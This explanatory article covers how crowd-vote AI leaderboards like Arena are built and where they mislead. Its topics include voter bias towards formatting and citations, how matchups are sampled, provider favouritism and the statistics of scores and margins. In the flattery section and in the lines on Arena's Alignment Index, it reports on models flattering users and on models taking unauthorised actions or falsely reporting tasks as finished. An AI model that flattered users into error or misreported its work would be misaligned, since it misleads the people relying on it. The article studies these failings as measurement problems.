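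The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, covering ten models and ten programming languages. Besides the public, 15 expert volunteers took part, following written guidelines. For the ranking, Zhuo and colleagues kept only conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. That left 4,731 votes, with at least 700 for each model. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, and the ranking stayed much the same when the researchers compared only programs in the same language or the same type of environment.

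Running the code lets visitors check how a page works and looks, which is hard to do by reading the source code. After asking for an event planner, one visitor entered a date, a time and a test event to see whether the form worked. The visitor then complained that the page looked boring and asked for more colour and emojis.

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often AI judges agreed with the human votes, with and without seeing the results of running the programs. Seeing screenshots and other results raised agreement for 13 of the 15 judges. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, where random guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Two judges from one model family got much worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, apparently because they handled the added images badly. The gains suggest that voters were responding to things that are hard to see from the code alone. But people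 weren't given the same test, so the results don't measure how much running the programs changed their votes.

### What a preference measures

Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared answers on Compar:IA by bold text, length, vocabulary and other features, controlling for which model wrote them. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference) in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and more varied vocabulary with 17% higher. These effects equal about 18 and 27 points on the usual rating scale, which can matter when the leading models are as close as those on Arena's text board. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

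Clear structure can make an answer better, so voters' preference for formatted answers isn't necessarily a bias, though critics often treat it as one. If formatting merely distracted voters, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven than the unadjusted one did. The differences were within the margins of error and some comparisons involved only ten models, so this doesn't prove that formatting reflects quality. Testing that would require showing people the same content in different layouts.

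Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more sources. They had a language model check about 800 conversations to see whether each source supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (the coefficients were 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, but they suggest that many voters notice citations without opening them.

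#### Flattery

An answer can also win by agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claims. They then compared preferred and rejected answers in Chatbot Arena's votes, Community Alignment, and HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less:

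| Claims in the conversation | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified, since a model should agree with a true claim. But on Chatbot Arena the gap was largest where the user was wrong. The researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, so this figure may come from a small sample and be imprecise. The result still suggests a drawback of letting people judge answers to their own prompts. They know best what they meant, but they are also the ones being corrected. The three datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these explains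 why Community Alignment shows so little of the effect.

Experiments also suggest that people tend to prefer flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

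Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions to change its manner but not its underlying knowledge. Under repeated pressure from a simulated user, a version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a truthfulness test, against 59.6% for the ordinary version. Nearly 400 people then used one version each to discuss policy or improve an email, and they rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. Versions told to flatter more were not rated higher than the ordinary one, so extra flattery may bring a developer little. But participants didn't compare answers side by side, and might judge differently if they saw the flattering answer next to a more accurate one.

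#### When experts recheck the votes

For text, experts disagree with public voters fairly often. Three experts rechecked 100 Search Arena votes and, leaving out ties, agreed with 68% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their 68% agreement is slightly higher than the agreement among the professional designers who judged user interfaces. Some of these disagreements with the public may come from taste, or from the experts not knowing what the visitor wanted.

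Surge AI, which sells paid annotation and so competes with free voting, reports a much worse result. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random votes would have agreed with Surge slightly more often. Either the figure includes ties, or the reviewed votes were unusual, or Surge was judging by a standard that the voters weren't using. Its examples are more persuasive than the percentage. In one, the losing answer correctly compared the sizes of two cake pans, while the winning answer said that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

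Arena's defenders can reply that a preference leaderboard measures preference, and that nobody promised it would measure anything else. The Decoder reports that when researchers criticised Arena's rankings in 2025, the company argued that it is good for models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences". Miroyan and colleagues also say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

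This is a good reply for a bedtime story but a weaker one for the cake pan. The visitor presumably wanted a cake that fitted the pan, and would probably have voted differently after measuring it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often named truthfulness as the value they wanted from AI. A quick vote can therefore conflict with what the voter would prefer on reflection, as well as with an expert's opinion.

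### Adding other evidence to votes

Arena has started to supplement votes with other evidence. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference. Its main agent leaderboard opened in June with five signals of how well people's tasks went. Arena counts a task as a "confirmed success" if the last button the user pressed was the approve button. It also looks for praise and complaints in the user's messages, and checks whether the model follows corrections.

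Some of these signals are still opinions, since a user can praise faulty work. Others depend heavily on how Arena defines them. The correction signal, called steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned no credit. A signal for recovering from failed computer commands had a similar flaw. Arena changed both definitions in the autumn, and many models' scores on the command signal shifted. In October it added an Alignment Index for behaviour that a satisfied user might never notice, such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished.

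## Choosing which models meet on each prompt

A leaderboard with K models has K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four models form 6 pairs, 11 models form 55, and the 427 models on Arena's text board form 90,951. Doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Few organisers can afford to judge every pair of models on every prompt. Suppose a study has 11 models and 1,000 prompts, and raters see two answers at a time. Judging every pair would take 55,000 screens and cost $71,500 at the pay, fee and speed assumed in the earlier cost example. With four answers per screen, each model meets three of its ten opponents at a time, so it must appear on at least four screens. That means at least 11 screens per prompt, and 11,000 screens would still cost about $24,000. An organiser with less money has to leave out some pairs on each prompt and estimate the missing results from the Bradley-Terry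 fit.

### Why wins have to run in both directions

Leaving pairs out is safe only if the remaining comparisons still link all the models, and the links have to include wins in both directions. Suppose a new model has met only one opponent and won all ten comparisons. The probability of ten straight wins is 39% if the new model is 400 points stronger, 91% if it is 800 points stronger, and 99% if it is 1,200 points stronger. Fitting the scores means finding the ones that make the results most probable. Here a higher score for the new model always makes the results more probable, so no finite score is the best fit.

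The same thing can happen to a whole group of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, cites the exact condition for avoiding this, which the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. published in 1957. However we divide the models into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A tie between the two groups meets this requirement for both if the fit counts it as half a win for each side.

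A new model normally meets this condition quickly. Even a model that should win 90% of its comparisons has a 90% chance of losing at least one of its first 22. Failing to meet the condition is more likely in small studies that include a very weak or very strong model. Some software penalizes extreme scores and so reports a finite score even when the condition isn't met, but how extreme that score is depends on the size of the penalty.

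Even a finite score can be a poor estimate, because errors build up along a chain of comparisons. If separate sets of votes determine the gaps between A and B and between B and C to within 20 points each, they determine the gap between A and C only to within about 28. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 comparisons among seven models whose true strengths they had set. The fit recovered the true order when every model could meet every other, but misplaced the four weakest when each model met only some of the others.

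### Random subsets

The simplest way to choose which models meet is to draw them at random. Reka, a company that develops AI models, did this in 2024 to compare its own models with its competitors'. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters from an outside data company saw a prompt with at most four answers and judged them according to written guidelines. Reka ranked 11 models on text and, separately, 10 models on questions about images.

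Since neither set of models fitted on one screen, the team used several screens for each prompt, each showing a different random subset of models, with all combinations equally likely. Eleven models give 330 possible sets of four. The text study had more than 1,000 prompts, balanced across tasks such as poetry, translation, mathematics and natural science. Raters could express stronger or weaker preferences, and the team dropped the weakest ones before computing scores. Reka had used the same kind of study when it released its Flash model, before its larger Core model was available.

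Giving all combinations an equal chance helps keep the ranking by Bradley-Terry score the same as the ranking by plain win rate, as it is in both of Reka's tables. A Bradley-Terry fit sets the scores so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If all models meet each other equally often, a model with more wins must then have a higher score. When some pairs meet more often than others, the two rankings can differ, and changing how often pairs meet can even reverse a ranking.

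#### How precise such a study is

Ormazabal and colleagues don't give the number of screens per prompt, but at least one four-answer screen for each of 1,000 prompts would give at least 6,000 comparisons. At that minimum, each of the 55 pairs of models gets an average of about 109 comparisons. For two evenly matched models, 109 comparisons measure the direct win rate to within about 9 percentage points, so a result of 55% to 45% could easily be luck.

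The fit does better than this because it also uses indirect evidence. If A and B have both met nine other models, those results help place A relative to B. The gap between two equal models would have a margin of error of about 65 points on the leaderboard scale if estimated from their direct comparisons alone. Using all 6,000 comparisons cuts that margin to about 28 points, assuming that all 11 models are about equally strong and the comparisons are independent. The six comparisons on a screen are not independent, so the margin should be about 29% wider, or 36 points.

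In Reka's 10-model table for questions about images, Reka Flash scored 1082 and Claude 3 Opus scored 1073, with no margins of error given. A 9-point lead means Flash should win about 51.3% of its meetings with Opus. With 10 models, one screen for each of 1,000 prompts would give 133 comparisons per pair and a margin of error of about 34 points on the gap. Reducing that to 9 points would take at least 14 screens per prompt, and probably more, because extra screens on the same prompt repeat the same answers.

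The table ranks Flash third and Opus fourth but doesn't show that the order might reverse if Reka repeated the study, though Ormazabal and colleagues do call Flash only "marginally better" than Opus. GPT-4V's 71-point lead over Reka Core and Core's 48-point lead over Flash are more convincing, because both would exceed the margin even with one screen per prompt.

Dropping slight preferences makes the most closely matched models harder to tell apart, because raters are most likely to have only a slight preference between them. If raters had a slight preference in 40 of the 109 comparisons between two models, the remaining 69 would measure the win rate to within about 12 percentage points. Dropping slight preferences can also make models look further apart, much as discarding ties does.

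#### Planned schedules

Random draws also leave some pairs with more comparisons than others. With 1,000 screens and 11 models, most pairs would get between 90 and 129. An organiser can avoid this by planning the subsets in advance. With 13 models, for example, 13 screens of four can put every pair together exactly once. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design, and Bradley and Terry presented their model in a paper about incomplete block designs. Such a plan works well for a commissioned study with a fixed list of models. It is harder to keep up on a public site, where new models arrive every week and nobody knows how many visitors will vote.

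### Adaptive sampling

Random sampling compares pairs with an obvious winner as often as close ones, and well-tested models as often as newcomers. Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the comparison that would help most. Even a site as large as Arena can be short of votes once it divides them by subject. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29.

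Chiang and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule for Chatbot Arena in 2024. For each pair, the operator estimates how much the results vary, divides by the number of votes so far, and takes the square root. This measures how uncertain the pair's win rate still is. The operator then repeats the calculation as if the pair had one more vote. The difference is the improvement that one more vote should bring, and the pair's chance of coming up next is proportional to it:

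chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

V is the estimated variance of the pair's results and n is its number of votes. The formula is undefined when n is zero, so a new pair needs at least one vote before the rule can apply. The table shows three pairs, using the simple variance p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's win rate. The variance in Chiang and colleagues' version also accounts for how likely the pair was to be chosen.

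| Votes so far | Stronger model's win rate | Uncertainty now | With one more vote | Improvement | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.1000 | 0.0981 | 0.00194 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.0500 | 0.0498 | 0.00025 | 1 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.0218 | 0.0217 | 0.00011 | 0.4 |

The number of votes a pair already has affects its chance of being chosen much more than how evenly matched the models are. A pair with a quarter as many votes as another is almost eight times as likely to come up, while an evenly matched pair is only about twice as likely as a very lopsided one. In practice, the rule mainly directs votes to new and neglected pairs.

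#### How many votes it saves

To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 past votes and used those scores to simulate new votes. Random sampling needed 54% more votes than adaptive sampling (6,800 versus 4,400) to estimate the pairs' win rates to a precision of 0.2. It needed only 5% more (17,200 versus 16,400) to estimate the models' scores to a precision of 0.3, which is about 52 points on the leaderboard scale.

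The saving on scores is probably small because the rule targets each pair's win rate separately. A model's score uses all of its comparisons, so comparing two models rarely has little effect on their scores if both have met many other opponents. The simulation also used voters who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real voters may not do.

An operator can instead choose comparisons that make the models' scores more precise. Most leaderboards publish one overall score per model, although *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* and similar work give a model many, so the margin of error that matters is the one on the overall score. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) presents a method that estimates how much each possible comparison would reduce the uncertainty in one chosen model's score, such as a newcomer's, and picks the comparison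 that would reduce it most. The paper tests this method against a version of Chiang and colleagues' rule that always picks the opponent that would most improve the estimate of the pair's win rate.

#### Matching models of similar strength

Another approach is to pair models with similar scores, as chess tournaments often do. A vote between two equal models is the most informative because its result is the hardest to predict. The information that a vote gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which makes it easy to see how much a mismatch costs:

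| Gap in points | Stronger model's chance of winning | Information, compared with equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 54.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 92% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 73% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 33% |

Avoiding huge mismatches saves votes, but matching the leading models more closely saves almost none. The top 15 models on Arena's text board in November 2026 were all within 34 points of each other. Ranking them takes many votes because the gaps are small, no matter which of them are paired.

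*Inclusion Arena* (2025) uses Chatbot Arena's data to simulate pairing only models with similar scores, with the maximum score gap set between 50 and 1,000 points. A narrow limit makes each vote more informative, but if it is too narrow, many models have too few chains of comparisons linking them to the rest. The fitted scores can then rank neighbouring models well but give the wrong distance between the top and bottom of the table.

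#### Ranking several answers at once

A voter can take in several images or videos quickly. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a public site where visitors see several models' outputs for the same prompt and either rank them or pick the best. The site estimates each model's strength and how uncertain that estimate is. It starts each new group with the model that has had the fewest comparisons, then adds opponents, favouring those of similar strength and those that the first model has rarely met. A new model therefore appears often until it has had about as many comparisons as the others.

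In a simulation with 50 models, this method settled on a stable ranking after 716 comparisons, while Elo with random pairs took 11,692. Li and colleagues report this as 16.3 times faster. But each comparison ranks four answers and so contains six pairs, for a total of 4,296. Counted in pairs, the method is only about 2.7 times faster. The running Elo score was also a weak baseline, which Chatbot Arena had already replaced the year before. The number of comparisons is still the better measure if a voter can rank four images in little more time than it takes to choose between two. For long text answers, the gain would be smaller.

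A tournament on a single prompt also produces a full ranking, and the voter compares only two answers at a time. Design Arena's visitors rank four answers with at most five choices, although four answers form six pairs. Five is the fewest that can guarantee a full ranking, because four answers have 24 possible orders and no choice is certain to rule out more than half of those that remain. To manage with five, the site has to choose later pairs based on earlier results, so the tournament is adaptive within each prompt even if the site picks the four models at random.

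#### Correcting for uneven sampling

Adaptive sampling makes some pairs meet more often than others, which can distort the scores. If voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this would affect only the margins of error. When they don't, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, and the pairs with the most votes influence the scores most. As Sargent and colleagues explain, two sampling rules can then produce different rankings from the same voters' preferences, however many votes the operator collects.

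Chiang and colleagues correct for uneven sampling by weighting each vote by one divided by the pair's chance of coming up. If one pair had a 4% chance and another had a 1% chance, a vote on the rarer pair counts four times as much. Each pair then has roughly the same total influence, as it would under random sampling. But a few votes on a very rare pair can get very large weights, which makes the scores less precise.

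The correction works only if every pair has some minimum chance of meeting. Sargent and colleagues note that a common way to ensure this is to spread some of the comparisons evenly over all pairs and use another rule for the rest. If each of 55 pairs must have at least a 0.5% chance, the operator spreads 27.5% of comparisons evenly and can direct the other 72.5% as it likes, for example towards close pairs or cheaper models.

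Their own method lowers the minimum by using an AI judge to predict which answers people would prefer on a large set of unrated prompts. It compares the judge's predictions with human votes where they exist, and uses the differences to correct the judge's bias. It also gives the judge a separate weight for each pair, so that poor predictions about one pair have little effect on the results. In simulations, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But it still needs human votes on every pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of meeting falls to zero, the estimate of its win rate can no longer gain precision at the usual speed, even with an AI judge, as long as people's choices are partly unpredictable.

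### Showing strong models more often

Public sites have another reason to sample unevenly. Their voters come for useful answers and may leave if they keep getting bad ones. An operator can keep them happier by showing the strongest models more often, but the weaker models then get fewer votes.

Singh and colleagues examined how Arena chose which models to pair. Their audit combined several sources covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops AI models and submits them to Arena, so they had a stake in the findings. They disclose this, and their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They say the project began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals. Singh and colleagues also criticise Arena's private testing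 and its retirement of older models.

The sampling rate is the share of a day's comparisons in which a model takes part. Since each comparison involves two models, the rates add up to 200%. With 40 models in rotation, equal treatment would give each one 5%. Singh and colleagues looked for the highest rate that any of a provider's models reached on any day:

| Provider | Highest daily sampling rate |
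|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

These figures show large differences, but they probably overstate the typical ones. They come from about 5,800 comparisons that the team collected from the site between January and March 2025, or about 65 a day if collected evenly. With so few, a model with a true rate of 20% would occasionally reach 30% by luck, and taking the highest day selects those cases. A provider with many models also has more chances of an unusually high day. A high rate just after a launch may be sensible, because a new model needs votes quickly.

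The totals over a longer period are harder to attribute to chance. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. These totals depend on the sampling rule, but also on how many models each company entered and how long those models stayed on the site.

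#### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, confirmed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience. The largest companies often have several of the best models, so they benefit most. LMArena adds that it still shows models from a wide range of providers.

LMArena also disputed the audit's figure for open models, objecting to a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and giving its own figure of 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The audit counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight models (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

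The company's explanation is plausible, and favouring good models is a reasonable way to run a free chat site. But it means Arena chose pairs partly to please visitors, when other pairs might have made the ranking more precise. The policy also favours models that already rank highly, because a model whose early score is too low appears less often, and the score takes longer to correct.

#### What fewer votes do to a margin

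Appearing more often does not by itself raise a model's score, because the model can win or lose the extra comparisons. It mainly narrows the score's margin of error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. A model with a tenth as many votes has a margin about 3.2 (√10) times as wide.

Suppose a site collects 10,000 votes. A model with a 34% sampling rate takes part in 3,400 of them, and a model with a 3.3% rate takes part in 330. If both have opponents of equal strength whose scores are already certain, the margin is about 12 points for the first model's score and about 37 for the second's. Only the first could be reliably separated from a model 20 points away whose score was also certain.

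Real margins don't always follow this rule closely. On Arena's vision board of March 2026, the ninth-place model had 57 times as many votes as the 17th-place model, so its margin should have been about 7.5 times narrower. It was only 2.7 times narrower, at 6 points against 16. This may be partly because a model's margin also reflects uncertainty about its opponents and about the effects of style, which more votes on that model alone can't remove.

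Frequent appearances also have commercial value. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt visitors send to it, so a model that appears ten times as often gives the company ten times as many examples of what visitors ask.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena adopt the adaptive rule from its own 2024 paper. They had seen no sign that the live site used it. The rule would still sample some models more than others, but based on uncertainty rather than rank. The main benefit would be that outsiders could check whether Arena was following it. The 2024 simulation suggests that the rule would require only modestly fewer votes, and visitors would see weaker models more often.

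### Arena's current policy

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives publicly available models a "typically uniform" chance of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, included showing new or leading public models more often as an example of these adjustments, but the current version omits it. Neither version gives the size of the adjustments, so readers can't work out a model's sampling rate from the policy.

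The policy also requires every comparison to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of comparisons to be between two public models. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of comparisons.

Arena inserts comparisons into some ordinary one-model chats, which brings in extra votes from people who didn't come to vote. According to its changelog, it has done this in 10% of those chats since March 2026, choosing both models at random. The extra votes narrow the margins however Arena divides its other comparisons among the models.

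Arena reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling, and states in its policy that the scores remain unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". When LMArena released its ranking software, Arena-Rank, it described reweighting as a recent upgrade meant to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. The 2024 paper had already included a form of reweighting, but LMArena's description suggests that the live leaderboard may not have fully used it during the audit period.

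The policy's claim is too strong, because reweighting can give a rarely sampled pair more influence but can't supply results for two models that never meet. Chiang and colleagues' own method requires every pair to have a nonzero chance of meeting, and Sargent and colleagues require the same. On a board with 427 models, many of them retired before the current leaders existed, a large share of pairs never meet, and the fit can connect them only through intermediate models.

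## Turning comparisons into scores, ranks and margins of error

### Fitting the scores

The usual way to fit the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the version behind Chatbot Arena. Each comparison becomes a row of numbers with one column per model. The model on the left of the screen gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and every other model gets 0. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if the right one did.

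Each model also has a coefficient, β, which is the logarithm of its strength. Multiplying a row by the coefficients gives β_left − β_right, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a predicted chance that the left model wins. The software finds the coefficients that make the recorded results most probable by minimizing the total penalty across all votes. Each vote's penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual result, so a 90% prediction adds 0.105 if it comes true and 2.303 if it fails.

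Suppose three models, A, B and C, have met 100 times in each pair:

| Pair | Wins for the first model | Wins the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 60.3 |
| B and C | 60 | 60.3 |
| A and C | 70 | 69.7 |

No three coefficients reproduce these results exactly, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairs. It puts A's coefficient 0.417 above B's, and B's 0.417 above C's.

Only the differences between scores matter, so the operator has to fix one model's score to determine the rest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena fixed the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, at 1,114.

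The last step multiplies the coefficients by a constant to put them on the leaderboard scale. With natural logarithms, the constant is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 173.7. (Huang and colleagues give it as 400, which is right only for base-10 logarithms.) In the example, 0.417 becomes 72 points, so if the operator fixes B at 1000, A scores 1072 and C scores 928.

### Ties

The plain model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counted each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie was worth half a win to each side. Huang and colleagues also describe the option of dropping ties.

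Dropping them spreads the scores out. Take the earlier case of a model that wins 36 comparisons in 100, loses 24 and ties 40. Its lead is 42 points if ties count as half a win and 70 points if they don't count. Arena publishes a version of its text board without ties, which shows the same effect in autumn 2026:

| Model | Ties as half a win | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526±10 | 1550±13 |
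| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503±3 | 1522±4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1276±4 | 1187±6 |

Gemini's lead over the old GPT-4 grows from 250 rating points to 363. A 250-point lead implies that Gemini would score 81% against the old GPT-4, counting a tie as half a win. A 363-point lead implies that it would win 89% of the votes that named a winner.

Dropping ties widens the margins as well as the gaps, so it doesn't make close models easier to tell apart. If a share t of the votes between two closely matched models are ties, dropping them multiplies both the gap and its margin by about 1/(1 − t). About 23% of Gemini 4 Carbon's votes were ties, which gives a factor of 1.3, and its margin widened from 10 points to 13. The order at the top hardly changes, and the first two models could rank anywhere from first to third on either board.

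An operator should still avoid mixing the two treatments of ties. Arena now mixes them to some extent, because its inserted comparisons leave out ties and its other votes include them.

A third option is to give ties a probability of their own. In the version that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, the chance of a tie is

P(tie) = ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 1, two equal models tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the models move apart. A tie then counts as evidence that two models are close. That is reasonable when a voter sees no difference, but less so for "both are bad", which may only mean that the prompt was too hard for either model.

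### Style control

Style control adds features of the two answers to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

Here z measures how much the answers differ in some feature, such as length, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. With several features, each has its own z and γ. LMSYS computed z as

z = normalised (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

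Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning, which is worth 43 points. The other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031, or about 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

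In August 2024, the adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Style control still matters in 2026. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1458 on Arena's text board and ranked 42nd, while GPT-4.5 Preview scored 1417 and ranked 125th. With it, both scored 1445, in 90th and 91st place. The two tables are from slightly different weeks of the autumn, but neither model's vote count changed much between them. A 41-point lead means voters preferred Gemini's answers about 56% of the time. The adjusted scores suggest that this preference would disappear if the two models' answers were alike in length and formatting.

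Someone who will read the models' answers as written may care more about the unadjusted score. The adjusted score is useful for judging content, but only if the regression has separated style from content correctly. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and might not have separated the two. For example, a model that reasons step by step writes longer answers. If the reasoning also makes those answers better, the length coefficient includes some of that benefit, and the adjustment lowers the model's score too much. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting properly.

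Arena also noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. On 26 August 2025, it announced that it would rank search models by the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit by default, because it wanted to study style in search first. A search answer may be long because it lists sources, for example, and a coefficient estimated from ordinary chat would correct for the wrong thing.

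The method works for any measurable influence on the vote. For example, Arena makes two corrections for its inserted comparisons by adding features to the same regression.

### Computing the margins

A margin of error estimates how much a score would change if the operator collected a new set of votes in the same way. Until July 2025, Arena estimated this by bootstrapping. The software draws, say, a million votes at random from a pool of a million, putting each one back after drawing it, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It fits the scores to this new set and repeats the process many times. The range containing the middle 95% of a model's scores is its margin of error.

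Bootstrapping is easy to understand but slow, because each round needs a complete fit. On 23 July 2025, Arena replaced it with a formula that gives the margins after a single fit, and reported that the two methods agreed closely. Statisticians call this kind of formula a sandwich, because it has one quantity on both sides of another:

Variance of the scores = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. G measures how far the actual results were from the predictions. With hundreds of models, both are large tables of numbers, but with two models each is a simple sum over the votes:

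H = sum of w × p(1 − p)

G = sum of w² × (y − p)²

where w is the weight of a vote, p is the predicted chance that A wins, and y is the result (1, 0, or ½ for a tie).

Suppose two equal models meet 1,000 times, with no ties and all weights set to 1. Then H and G are both 250, the variance is 250/250², or 0.004, and the margin on the gap is 21.5 points. If 300 of the votes are ties, they match the prediction exactly and add nothing to G, so G falls to 175 and the margin shrinks to 18 points. A simpler formula that uses only H would still give 21.5.

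The sandwich also handles weights correctly. If every vote has a weight of 2, as in Chatbot Arena's treatment of ties, H doubles and G quadruples, so the margin stays the same. Counting the weights as extra votes would make the margin 29% too narrow.

Unequal weights widen the margins. When Arena changed its formula, it also improved how it gives more weight to pairs that rarely meet. It warned that margins would widen and more models would tie, especially on boards with fewer votes, such as vision.

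#### What the margins cover and leave out

These margins cover chance variation in which votes came in. They assume that a new set of votes would come from the same kinds of visitors, asking the same kinds of questions about the same models. If Arena's visitors are younger than the public, more votes from them will narrow the margin around what younger people prefer, but the score may remain just as far from what the public prefers.

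The margins don't show whether the Bradley-Terry model fits, either. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60% to 40%, and an operator collects a million votes spread evenly over the three pairs. The three scores will be almost equal, and the margin on each gap will be about 1 point. But the Bradley-Terry model will predict 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 10 percentage points.

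Chiang and colleagues used the sandwich formula partly because it remains valid in such cases, though only in a limited sense. It gives the right margin of error around the scores that best fit the whole pool, even if no set of scores fits it well.

Resampling single votes and using the formula above can also both understate the effect of chance, because they treat votes as independent. If one person casts 50 votes and always prefers short answers, those votes contain less information than 50 votes from different people. An operator who knows who cast each vote can instead resample voters, keeping each voter's votes together, as the study of image-compression models did with its raters.

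### From scores to ranks

Arena's rank column orders models by score alone, so no two models share a rank. The rank spread beside it accounts for the margins of error by showing each model's best and worst possible ranks. Arena defines the best as one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

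In autumn 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th on Arena's text board with a score of 1485±10, an interval from 1475 to 1495. Eight models had intervals entirely above 1495, so its best possible rank was 9th. Its worst was 50th, a range of 42 ranks.

A rank is also harder to determine because it compares a model with all the others at once. Suppose 20 models are equally good and each score has a margin of 5 points. For two models chosen in advance, the combined margin is about 7 points (the square root of 5² + 5²), and luck will produce a larger gap only one time in 20. The first and last models are identified only after the scores are known, and luck alone will put them about 9.5 points apart on average. Luck will produce a gap of more than about 13 points between them only one time in 20.

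Arena's rule separates two models only if their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than a test of two models. In this example the gap must be more than 10 points, which is still less than 13, and the rule would separate the first and last of the 20 equal models more than a third of the time. The rank spreads may therefore be somewhat too narrow in crowded parts of the board.

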